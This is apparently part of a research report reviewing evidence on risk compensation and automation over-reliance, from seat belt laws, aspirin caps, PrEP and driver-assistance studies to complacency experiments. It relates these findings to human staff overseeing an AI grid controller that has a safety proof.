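Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, though by much less than the federal road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant sign of compensation. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Laws that police could enforce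 only after stopping a driver for something else had a weaker and less certain effect. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in most versions of the analysis, though they should have if belts had made drivers careless.

Occupant deaths fell by about 5 per cent in the year a strong law took effect and by more than 8 per cent after four or more years, when deaths among people outside the vehicles had still not risen. These later results are relevant to Trammell's warning about looking for compensation too soon.

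However, when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, a change from a weak law to a strong one was associated with more deaths among non-occupants in three of four versions of the analysis. The data therefore do not rule out a modest shift of risk onto others. They also do not separate out the extra risk that drivers impose on themselves. Someone who speeds on an empty road mostly endangers the people in the car, and that added risk would appear only as a smaller fall in occupant deaths.

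### Crash records and death rates

Crash tests and records of actual crashes suggest that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 per cent. Studies of whole states put the figure nearer 10 per cent. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, explain much of the gap by separating two probabilities:

P(death) = P(crash) · P(death | crash)

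A crash test measures only the risk of harm once a crash has happened, and police records contain only people who have crashed. Neither source can show whether belted drivers crash more often because they feel safe and take more risks, or less often because cautious people are the ones who buckle up. A safety proof has the same limitation, since it bounds harm only while its assumptions hold.

The gap between 50 per cent and 10 per cent does not measure the offset, because a law changes the habits of only some drivers. Suppose that a belt reduces its wearer's risk of death by 45 per cent and that a law raises belt use from 50 to 70 per cent. Deaths should then fall by about 12 per cent even if nobody drives differently. An observed fall of 5 to 9 per cent could mean that drivers partly compensated, or that the law persuaded fewer people to wear belts than this example assumes.

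Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from roughly 70 to 92 per cent between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2 per cent. They consider this circumstantial support for the smaller estimates. But this kind of before-and-after comparison cannot separate the protection a device gives from changes in how carefully people drive, how much they drive and who uses the device. Over 23 years, more driving or more phone use at the wheel could have hidden a large benefit.

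In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including people who had no accident. During that time, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get these devices, so a simple comparison of cars with and without them would have made the devices look more effective than they were. After allowing for this, they found that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had probably used the extra safety to make faster trips.

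That conclusion goes further than the data. The study did not measure speed, and the sample contained only 16 accidents with a visible injury or worse. Federal engineers had estimated that early airbags would reduce the chance of injury by 20 per cent. Even if every car in the sample had an airbag, that would be a difference of about three accidents, too few to distinguish from chance.

### Racing drivers

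Motor racing removes many of these difficulties. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, the cars are similar, safety equipment is compulsory and the organisers record every race. Using data from 1972 to 1993, Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), a car that was 10 per cent safer led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving. If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, this offsets a little under a fifth of the safety gain. Total injuries still fell, according to the study's conclusion, quoted in Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010).

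Pope and Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' Is Racin'"*, found that after NASCAR required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but the number of accidents per race went up. The risk to spectators and pit crews, who had no such protection, also rose. Peltzman claimed to see the same pattern on ordinary roads, but the evidence is much better for NASCAR.

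*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so changes in driver behavior may have completely offset the safety benefit. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them.

Racing drivers have far more to gain from extra risk than commuters do, so results from racing are a poor guide to how most people react to seat belts. They may be more relevant to companies that lose business to less cautious rivals when they keep a wide safety margin.

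### Safety caps on aspirin

A medicine cap resembles a domain-restricted proof more closely than a seat belt does, because it blocks one route to harm from one product and leaves the rest of the medicine cabinet unchanged. In 1972 US regulators required protective caps on aspirin, until then the substance most often involved in the poisoning of young children. The caps also have a specification of a kind, a federal test standard that a design can pass even if up to a fifth of the children on the test panel open it within ten minutes. The official term is therefore "child-resistant", but many people say "childproof".

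The economist Kip Viscusi reported in 1984 that child-resistant caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings. He also found that poisonings from painkillers overall had trended upward since 1972, which he attributed to parents becoming less careful with medicines, including those without protective caps. He called this the lulling effect.

Viscusi's account contains several responses to the new caps. Some parents found them so awkward that they left them off, and an open bottle is worse than one with an ordinary lid. The caps made closing the bottle more trouble, so this response requires no false belief about safety. The nearest equivalent for a proof would be operating restrictions so tiresome that staff bypass them. Other parents trusted the caps too much and left the bottles within reach, which is false assurance, but affects only the protected product.

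The spillover to other products is the most relevant part of the comparison with safety proofs. A parent who stops locking the cabinet because the aspirin is now "childproof" exposes a child to everything else in it. The lock protected against many hazards, but the cap made it seem unnecessary by addressing one of them. A grid company that shrank its voltage team after a proof about line overloads would be making a similar mistake.

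Showing that this happened is much harder than explaining how it could. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi (1985) repeated that poisonings had risen for related products without safety caps, and suggested that people's responses to a safety device might more than cancel its benefit. But he conceded that he could not separate the effect of the cap requirement from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

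The death figures look quite different. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for the caps, reported in *National Poison Prevention Week Reminds Consumers To Protect Young Children From Poisons* that deaths of young children from aspirin had fallen by 72 per cent since 1972. This raw before-and-after figure includes the effects of every other improvement over the same years. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency, estimated in 2002 that the caps themselves had reduced the death rate from aspirin by 34 per cent and prevented about 90 deaths. In an earlier analysis, described in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, the agency's staff estimated that caps on aspirin and prescription medicines together had saved about 700 children. They allowed for the general decline in accidental child deaths, changes in how much of each medicine people used, and a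 fall in deaths from aspirin that adults had given as treatment.

Viscusi and Rodgers could both be right, because Viscusi counted poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths. A cap that takes a child several minutes to open may not stop the child from swallowing some tablets, but it gives a parent more time to walk in before the dose becomes fatal. The number of poisonings could then stay the same while deaths fell.

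Estimates of the caps' effect also depend on what would have happened without them, and small changes in that assumption alter the result considerably. Aspirin poisonings had been falling since the 1950s, as FEE, an American free-market organisation, notes in an article critical of the rule. Deaths fell by 72 per cent. If, for illustration, they would have fallen by 58 per cent anyway, then for every 100 deaths before the rule there would have been 42 without caps and 28 with them, a reduction of a third, which is close to Rodgers's estimate. If they would have fallen by 72 per cent anyway, the caps had no effect on deaths. Nobody can observe how many deaths there would have been without caps, and the statistical methods for estimating that number all assume that some earlier or parallel trend would have continued.

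Another weakness in the evidence for a spillover is that many households switched from aspirin to paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) during the 1970s. With more paracetamol in the home, more children would swallow it even if their parents were as careful as ever. To detect a loss of care, a study would need the number of poisonings per bottle in people's homes, and ideally data on where parents kept the bottles.

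Shares of poisonings can also mislead. Among 273 poisonings treated at three regional poison centres, the share from aspirin and related drugs fell from 19 per cent in 1970 to 11 per cent in 1980. The share from household products fell from 36 to 21 per cent, and the share from other medicines rose from 45 to 68 per cent. This rise is weak evidence of a spillover, because the shares must add up to 100 per cent. The share from other medicines could have risen without any increase in the number of such cases, simply because there were fewer poisonings of the other two kinds.

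Rodgers's estimate covers only deaths from aspirin, so it cannot show that safety caps reduced poisoning deaths overall. It would not include a child who died after swallowing an uncapped painkiller other than aspirin. The best check is the total number of accidental poisoning deaths of young children from all household products, which fell by 63 per cent over roughly the same period, according to the CPSC. Any spillover was therefore too small to reverse the overall improvement, though it may have slowed it. The claim that safety caps did more harm than good has little support if harm means deaths. It is still unknown whether the caps made parents less careful with other medicines.

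### Flood levees and HIV drugs

Engineers define a levee's domain numerically, and a common standard in the United States is the flood with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one larger flood is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 per cent. Yet federal rules do not require homeowners behind a levee that meets this standard to buy flood insurance, and people may reasonably take that as a sign that the land is safe.

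Geographers use the term "levee effect" for the building that follows the construction of a levee. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of flooding from 5 to 1 per cent. Then f is 0.8 in the previous section's break-even formula, so the value of property on the land can grow fivefold before expected losses return to their old level. If water that overtops the levee does twice as much damage to each building, the limit is two and a half times the original value. These figures are invented, but they show why frequent small losses can give way to rare large ones. Data on real towns are hard to interpret because governments tend to build levees where people already want to live, so a town with a levee might have grown just as fast without it.

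PrEP, medication taken to prevent HIV, offers a cleaner test of spillover because it does not protect against syphilis, gonorrhoea or chlamydia. Traeger and colleagues (2019) studied people who started PrEP in the Australian state of Victoria, nearly all of them gay or bisexual men. Among the 1,378 participants with earlier test records, the rate of these infections rose from 69.5 to 98.4 per 100 people per year, an increase of about 41 per cent. But people on PrEP have regular check-ups, which find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. After adjusting for more frequent testing, the increase was 12 per cent.

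Most of the apparent spillover therefore came from better measurement. The same could happen after a safety proof if a company installed new monitoring at the same time and began to record faults it had previously missed. Even the remaining 12 per cent may not be an effect of the drug, since some people probably start PrEP because they already expect to take more risks. A modest increase in these infections can also be acceptable in exchange for protection against HIV, because antibiotics usually cure them, while HIV lasts for life.

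*Give PrEP a chance* objects to discussing the drugs in terms of risk compensation at all, and says later work has proved Peltzman's results wrong. That criticism is fair when applied to his claim that riskier driving completely offset the benefits of car safety regulation, but it does not rule out partial offsets, which Crandall and Graham found in the same kind of data.

### When people compensate

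The results vary too much for a single typical offset to mean much. James Hedlund, an American road safety researcher, proposed in *Risky Business* (2000) that people are likely to compensate when they notice the protection, it affects them, they have a motive to take more risk, and they are free to change their behaviour.

These conditions fit the evidence fairly well. A racing driver knows exactly what equipment is in the car, gains from every second saved, and decides how closely to follow a rival. An ordinary driver may not know that the steering column absorbs energy, and often has to drive at the speed of traffic. Parents handle a safety cap every time they open the bottle, save effort by leaving it off, and have nobody to stop them. The conditions are less useful for predicting the size of the response, because they set no threshold for how strong a motive must be.

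Barry Pless, a Canadian paediatrician and injury researcher, argued in *Risk Compensation: Revisited and Rebutted* (2016) that risk compensation is overstated and that opponents use it against measures that work. The history of safety caps supports his second point. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* attributes to Viscusi an estimate that people's response to the rules killed an additional 3,500 children a year. The CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) reports that 55 American children under five died from accidental poisoning with medicines or household chemicals in 1989, so the 3,500 makes sense only as a number of poisonings, most of which are not fatal. Peltzman complained that people had taken him for an opponent of seat belts, which he called "a complete misunderstanding".

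Pless's argument is weaker if he means that compensation hardly ever matters. The racing studies are hard to explain without it, and a proof may meet Hedlund's conditions more fully than a seat belt does. A company that buys a grid controller because of its proof has noticed the protection, and it can save money by running lines closer to their limits. But the company has much less freedom to compensate if a regulator sets the reserve margins and inspection schedule and does not relax them just because a proof exists.

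## Fleet data and field trials of driver assistance

Unlike seat belts, medicine caps and levees, driver assistance takes over part of a person's job, as an AI controller on a power grid would. Millions of cars now have it, and cameras and onboard sensors can record what drivers do with the effort it saves them, which crash statistics cannot show. Its limits also resemble those of a domain-restricted proof, because the systems work well in some conditions and the driver has to cover the rest. An attentive driver has the same role as the alert control-room staff in the grid example.

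### Emergency features and partial automation

Emergency features act only when there is danger. Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car that is about to hit something, lane departure prevention steers a drifting car back into its lane, and warnings alert the driver. Partial automation works continuously, combining adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, with lane centering, which steers. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

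According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body funded by American car insurers, most drivers leave emergency features on all the time. They have to switch partial automation on, and most do so only occasionally. Driverless taxis, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains, need no human supervision in the conditions they can handle, so they have no driver whose attention could lapse.

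Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation suggest that partial automation should change drivers' behaviour more than automatic emergency braking does. A driver may go months without noticing that a car can brake by itself, and gains no free time from it. Partial automation is obvious to the driver whenever it is on, and it makes looking at a phone much easier.

### Four weeks with a partly automated Volvo

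Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, studied 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo had designed the car's partial automation mainly for long highway trips in steadily flowing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The researchers told participants to use the car as they would their own, and filmed them driving.

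Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automatic steering engaged through more curves and tunnels. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The trial's preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), gives the share of highway driving time that each group spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else that took their eyes and hands:

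| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, partial automation | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with the automation than without it, presumably because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. By the second fortnight, they were more distracted with it. Similarly, the AAA Foundation (2023) found in a separate experiment that partial automation initially increased drivers' mental workload, but that the workload on easy roads fell after about six weeks of practice. Researchers who ran a study for a few days could therefore conclude that automation makes drivers more attentive.

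Driving with both hands off the wheel was rarer. In group A it rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of the time with the automation on, and in group C from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent. Group B almost never did it.

The researchers were surprised that Group C's members were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They had used the automation for about 26 hours in total, compared with about three hours in each of the other groups. Reagan and colleagues suggest that this much experience in conditions where the system performs well may have brought on inattention sooner. If they are right, good performance inside a domain makes people lose the care they need outside it, and a correct proof would help to produce that kind of performance.

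The trial is too small to establish this. Group C also had newer software, and the researchers recruited it under a different rule about highway driving. Its training stressed the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B heard more about the automation's domain and limitations. Any of these differences could explain the result. Group B's figure of 24.7 per cent comes from only about 36 minutes of driving, or about nine minutes of distraction. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported earlier that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month, but this does not add much because the finding came from an earlier version of group A's data.

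Drivers also chose when to switch the automation on. Some may have done so before a distracting task, such as unwrapping a sandwich, that they would otherwise have done while driving manually. Distraction during manual driving should then have fallen as drivers learned to do this. It fell in group B but rose in groups A and C, so this is at best part of the explanation.

### Learning to satisfy a monitor

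Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month. The car used turning force on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. If it detected no force for a while, it showed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and disabled the automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

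IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on drivers who covered a little over 12,000 miles with the automation on. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while cases that went beyond the first reminder fell by 64 per cent. Video showed the drivers looking away and doing other things more often around the time of the alerts. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to nudge the wheel in time, so the fall in serious alerts did not show that they had become more careful.

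The monitor's specification of attention was, in effect, force on the wheel, and drivers found they could meet it without paying much attention. A lack of force was also a poor sign of inattention, since about half of the alerts came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The sample was small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out. Still, a grid company that checked its staff's vigilance by asking them to click a button every ten minutes could expect similar results.

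### Two kinds of warning in 195,743 cars

Emergency features can also change behaviour. In *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025) analysed telematics (data that cars record and send to the manufacturer) from 195,743 cars that a large carmaker sold in 2018 and 2019. They compared cars that had one of two kinds of warning with cars that had no assistance. The first kind, blind spot detection, shows a light when another vehicle is approaching alongside. The second kind, lane departure and forward collision warnings, which buyers almost always get together, requires the driver to respond immediately.

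Drivers with blind spot detection braked hard 6.76 per cent less often per day and sped 9.34 per cent less often. Drivers with urgent warnings (lane departure and forward collision) braked hard 5.65 per cent more often and sped 5.34 per cent more often. Both differences grew with time. *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an article from Agarwal's business school, Texas McCombs, reports that each additional month brought 0.40 per cent less speeding with blind spot detection and 0.32 per cent more with the urgent warnings. Speeding here meant driving much faster than the average on the same stretch of road, whatever the legal limit.

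Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of thinking each warning prompts. An urgent alarm triggers a fast, automatic reaction from which drivers learn little, and drivers may take frequent alarms as a sign that the car is keeping them safe. A blind spot light gives drivers time to reflect, so they gradually improve their habits. To test this explanation, the researchers predicted that women would be slower than men to take extra risks after urgent warnings and quicker to learn from the informative ones. New Atlas' *Your car’s 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving* reports that the data matched this prediction.

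The check supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because telematics doesn't record what drivers think. A forward collision warning is supposed to make people brake, so some of the extra hard braking may show that the warning works, but that would not explain the extra speeding. The researchers adjusted for vehicle features and driver demographics, but people who choose different safety packages may differ in other ways.

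The worse driving appears to have offset only a small part of the safety benefit. Yang and colleagues calculate that extra hard braking reduced the collision benefit of the urgent warnings by 1.71 per cent and extra speeding by 1.66 per cent. New Atlas gives the overall reduction in collisions as 15 per cent for these warnings and 19 per cent for blind spot detection. Even if the 1.71 and 1.66 are percentage points of the collision rate rather than shares of the benefit, each would offset only about a tenth of the 15 per cent reduction.

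### Crashes in cars with emergency features

Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, examined all cars registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, together with police accident reports. Carmakers introduced driver assistance in different versions of the same model at different times, so the economists could compare very similar cars with and without it. For example, the most expensive version of the Acura MDX got it in the 2015 model year, the middle version got it in 2018, and the cheapest did not get it during the study. Most of the features were emergency ones, though the package could include adaptive cruise control.

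Driver assistance reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14 per cent and multi-vehicle accidents by 11 per cent. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The estimated change in fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero, but the data were compatible with a range from a 22 per cent fall to a 28 per cent rise.

These results already include the effects of anything drivers did in response, such as texting more or driving faster. Two of the three economists had concluded in 2006 that drivers' behaviour offset the benefits of airbags and antilock brakes, so they were unlikely to overlook a similar effect here. They found no significant change in the distance people drove, and owners of the equipped versions differed little in age or income from earlier owners. But the study cannot show how large any offset was, because an 11 per cent fall could be the technology's full effect or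 what remained of a potential 20 per cent fall.

Estimates for single features are larger. For *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety agency, matched data on 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49 per cent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55 per cent for crashes of this kind with moderate or worse injuries.

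PARTS had no data on how far each car had travelled, so it used crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road, because a car's own emergency braking does not prevent those. Suppose a group of cars without the feature hits other cars from behind 100 times and is hit from behind 100 times, and that with the feature the numbers are 50 and 100. The method gives a reduction of 50 per cent. If the feature also made drivers careless and raised both numbers by a tenth, to 55 and 110, the method would still give 50 per cent, although the true reduction would be 45 per cent. The method therefore misses carelessness that increases every kind of crash, as a general spillover would. The Texas study is a better check for such carelessness because it counted all reported accidents.

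The two results are easy to reconcile. If, for illustration, a quarter of a car's accidents were rear-end crashes of the kind that automatic braking can prevent, halving them would cut total accidents by an eighth, or 12.5 per cent. By the break-even formula, exposure to the remaining risk would have to grow by a seventh to cancel the gain.

Insurance claims also fall as carmakers add features. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that, among Mazdas from the 2015 to 2023 model years, cars with only front automatic braking had 13 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and cars with the fullest bundle had 39 per cent fewer. The fuller bundles came on newer cars with better versions of the older features, so the number of features does not explain the whole difference. Much of the improvement came from automatic braking in reverse,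 which prevents bumps in car parks but few deaths. An alert for tired or distracted drivers brought no further reduction, perhaps because it seldom came on.

### Crashes in cars with partial automation

The evidence for partial automation is much weaker. In the PARTS data, cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance ran off the road 5.3 per cent less often than cars with neither. For cars that also had lane centering, the steering component of partial automation, the reduction was 4.4 per cent, which is not meaningfully different.

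Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared crash rates for Nissans and BMWs with and without partial automation. Nissans that had it were 26 per cent less likely to hit another car from behind on highways than Nissans with automatic braking alone. But the difference was even larger, at 43 per cent, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the gap in lane departure crashes was larger in the dark. Among BMWs there was no significant difference in lane departure crashes. Cicchino concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes.

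Her results also do not show that partial automation causes crashes. The BMW estimate is compatible with a reduction of about a third or an increase of about a sixth. Only 6 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstate highways, where partial automation could help most. If drivers used partial automation for half of their driving on those roads, even a perfect system would prevent only 3 per cent of all crashes. By the same arithmetic, a system that doubled the risk of such crashes while it was on would add only 3 per cent. Studies of this size could easily miss either effect. The cars were also early designs, and newer systems may do better or worse.

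A more basic problem is that Cicchino, like PARTS, knew which features a car had but not whether they were on when it crashed. Since 2021 a federal order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes of cars with driving automation. IIHS calls it the only national reporting requirement of its kind. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents descriptive statistics from data collected under the order and makes no claims about safety. To turn a count of crashes with a system on into a crash rate, researchers also need to know how many miles people drove with it on, and they need data from similar miles without it for comparison.

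### How attention and crashes can fall together

The loss of attention and the reduction in crashes come mostly from different technologies, but many cars have both kinds. Drivers can become less attentive and still crash less often, because automatic braking corrects some of their mistakes. If it prevents 49 per cent of rear-end crashes, the break-even formula implies that dangerous situations would have to become 96 per cent more frequent for those crashes to return to their old level.

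The margin is far smaller for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. PARTS found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced crashes with this group by 8.5 per cent. A rise of about 9 per cent in dangerous situations involving them would cancel that benefit. A distracted driver might therefore hit more pedestrians even while hitting fewer cars.

None of these systems was sold with a proof. Volvo repeatedly reminded drivers in its manual that they were responsible, but many still became inattentive as they got used to a car that usually steered well. A reliable grid controller might make its operators inattentive in the same way, with or without a proof. To find out what a proof adds, researchers would have to give two groups equally reliable systems and tell only one group about the proof.

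## Controlled experiments on over-reliance

In a laboratory, researchers can make automation fail when they choose and count how many people notice, whereas on the road they have to wait for a failure. They can also assign people to conditions at random, which avoids the problem that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy cars with airbags. But laboratory sessions are short, many participants are students, and their mistakes don't hurt anyone, so the results may not carry over to a real control room.

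### Monitoring while busy with something else

Psychologists use "complacency" for much of what this report calls over-reliance. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed low or stayed high throughout. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

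After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well whether or not the reliability varied. So people can monitor a machine, but they stop doing it well when other work competes for their attention. Occasional noticeable drops in reliability give them a reason to check the automation again, which they lack when its reliability is constant. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so a good record probably doesn't fully explain why people caught less of what it missed.

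Control-room staff usually have other work besides monitoring the controller. This result suggests that a grid company could protect itself by making monitoring one person's only job, although the company might see that job as the easiest to cut once it has a safety proof.

Harm does not necessarily increase when staff catch a smaller share of failures. Suppose a routine misses 10 malfunctions in every 100 and staff catch 8 of those, leaving 2 unnoticed. If a better routine misses only 4, staff need to catch just 2 to do as well as before, but if they catch only 1, then 3 go unnoticed and the result is worse. Experiments of this kind measure the share of missed malfunctions that staff catch, not total risk. That share affects r in the grid example, the probability of harm once an assumption has failed.

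### More automation and harder falls

The degree of automation is how much of a task a system does. It may only gather information, or it may also interpret the information, choose an action and carry it out. The "lumberjack effect" (the higher the tree, the harder it falls) is the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

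In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, which rests largely on their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed routine work better and reported a lower workload, but they were less aware of what the system was doing and performed worse after it failed.

Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after the automation broke down completely. Five found that people did worse if they had previously had more automation, three found essentially no relation, and one found the opposite. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. It can therefore show the direction of an effect but not its size.

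The meta-analysis also found that the trade-off was much stronger when automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions. In this group of experiments, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. But only two experiments in the group measured performance after a failure, and the researchers looked for such patterns after seeing the data. Their explanation is still plausible. People who choose the actions themselves have to keep track of the system's state, which they need to know if they suddenly have to take over.

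If a company responds to a safety proof by letting the controller give instructions rather than advice, control-room staff will lose practice and awareness because their job has changed, even if they never hear of the proof.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

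Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure in the simulator was a valve that did not close, while the computer support went on working, so it would be no surprise if more support helped the crews deal with it. In the awareness test, the crews had to say which measurements mattered, not what their current values were. Each ordering of the conditions had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them less involved, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

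These are good objections, but the first makes the experiment more useful for thinking about proofs. A grid controller with a safety proof may work exactly as specified while a worn line sags or a communication link breaks. Such failures resemble the stuck valve, and the simulator results are somewhat reassuring about them. If the controller sends bad instructions because a sensor has drifted outside its stated limits, the failure is more like those in the meta-analysis.

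In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot use data on one to deduce how people will perform in the other. If they are right, flight simulations on a personal computer provide little evidence about control rooms, and it would be risky to assume that results from a nuclear plant hold for a power grid.

### Following a robot that had performed badly

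Proofs also give a system a kind of official standing, and people may defer to it even after seeing the system make mistakes. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Tech Research Institute studied deference to a robot in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). The robot guided volunteers through a building, performing badly for some of them, and then directed them during a mock fire. As CBS News reported, every volunteer followed it during the fire, even those it had guided badly, which surprised the researchers.

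The researchers suggested that people saw the robot as an authority, and that stress made them more willing to obey it. In simulations without an emergency, people were less likely to trust a faulty robot. If control-room staff behave the same way, they may defer to a certified controller most readily on a day of extreme demand, when the proof's assumptions are most likely to fail.

Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment cannot show whether bad performance slightly reduced trust. The volunteers may also have trusted the university more than the robot, since they could reasonably assume that researchers would not lead them into danger.

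### Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study that randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They had done well in tests, but few cars had them in the early 1980s. The study tested risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at the level they are willing to accept. On that theory, better brakes will not reduce accidents in the long run because they do not change that level.

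The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving style and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The taxis with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents overall. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated. Some drivers paid less attention because they felt safer, which is a response to a real gain in safety. Others overestimated what the brakes could do in certain conditions, which is false assurance. Accident counts combine the two effects, which need different remedies because better information would correct only the overestimate.

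NHTSA, the American road safety agency, got a different result when it lent ordinary drivers instrumented cars for two months, one with anti-lock brakes and one without. The type of brake had no significant effect on any measure of driving the agency examined. A month may be too short for habits to change, and many drivers rarely brake hard enough to notice the difference. Taxi drivers spend all day at the wheel and can earn more by driving faster. The different results therefore fit Hedlund's conditions for compensation, though they could also reflect differences in what the researchers measured.

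A review by the Flemish road safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) reports that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents, such as anti-lock brakes, than for devices that reduce injuries, such as airbags. One explanation is that drivers can feel better brakes working but normally get no feedback from an airbag until they crash.

Staff who work with a grid controller will get used to how well it prevents accidents, whether or not it has a safety proof. Any additional effect of the proof on their behaviour must therefore come from what people tell them about it or from changes the company makes to their work.

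### A helmet in a balloon game

Spillover is hard to find in population data, as the record of aspirin caps showed. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, looked for it directly by giving people protection that could not help them. They told 80 people that the study was about eye tracking, then randomly assigned 39 to wear a fake tracker mounted on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear one mounted on a baseball cap.

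Everyone then played a computer game with 30 balloons. Each button press inflated a balloon a little and earned fictional money. Players could stop and bank their earnings at any time, but each balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, and they lost any unbanked money from a balloon that burst. On balloons that did not burst, the helmet group pressed 40.4 times on average and the cap group 31.1 times. The difference is 30 per cent, or 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences, but the groups did not differ in anxiety.

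Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing a helmet makes people think of safety, which makes them bolder in general. They warn that if this also happens outside the laboratory, people protected against one hazard may take risks that the protection doesn't cover. A proof about line overloads might then make staff bolder about voltage, even if they knew exactly what the proof covered.

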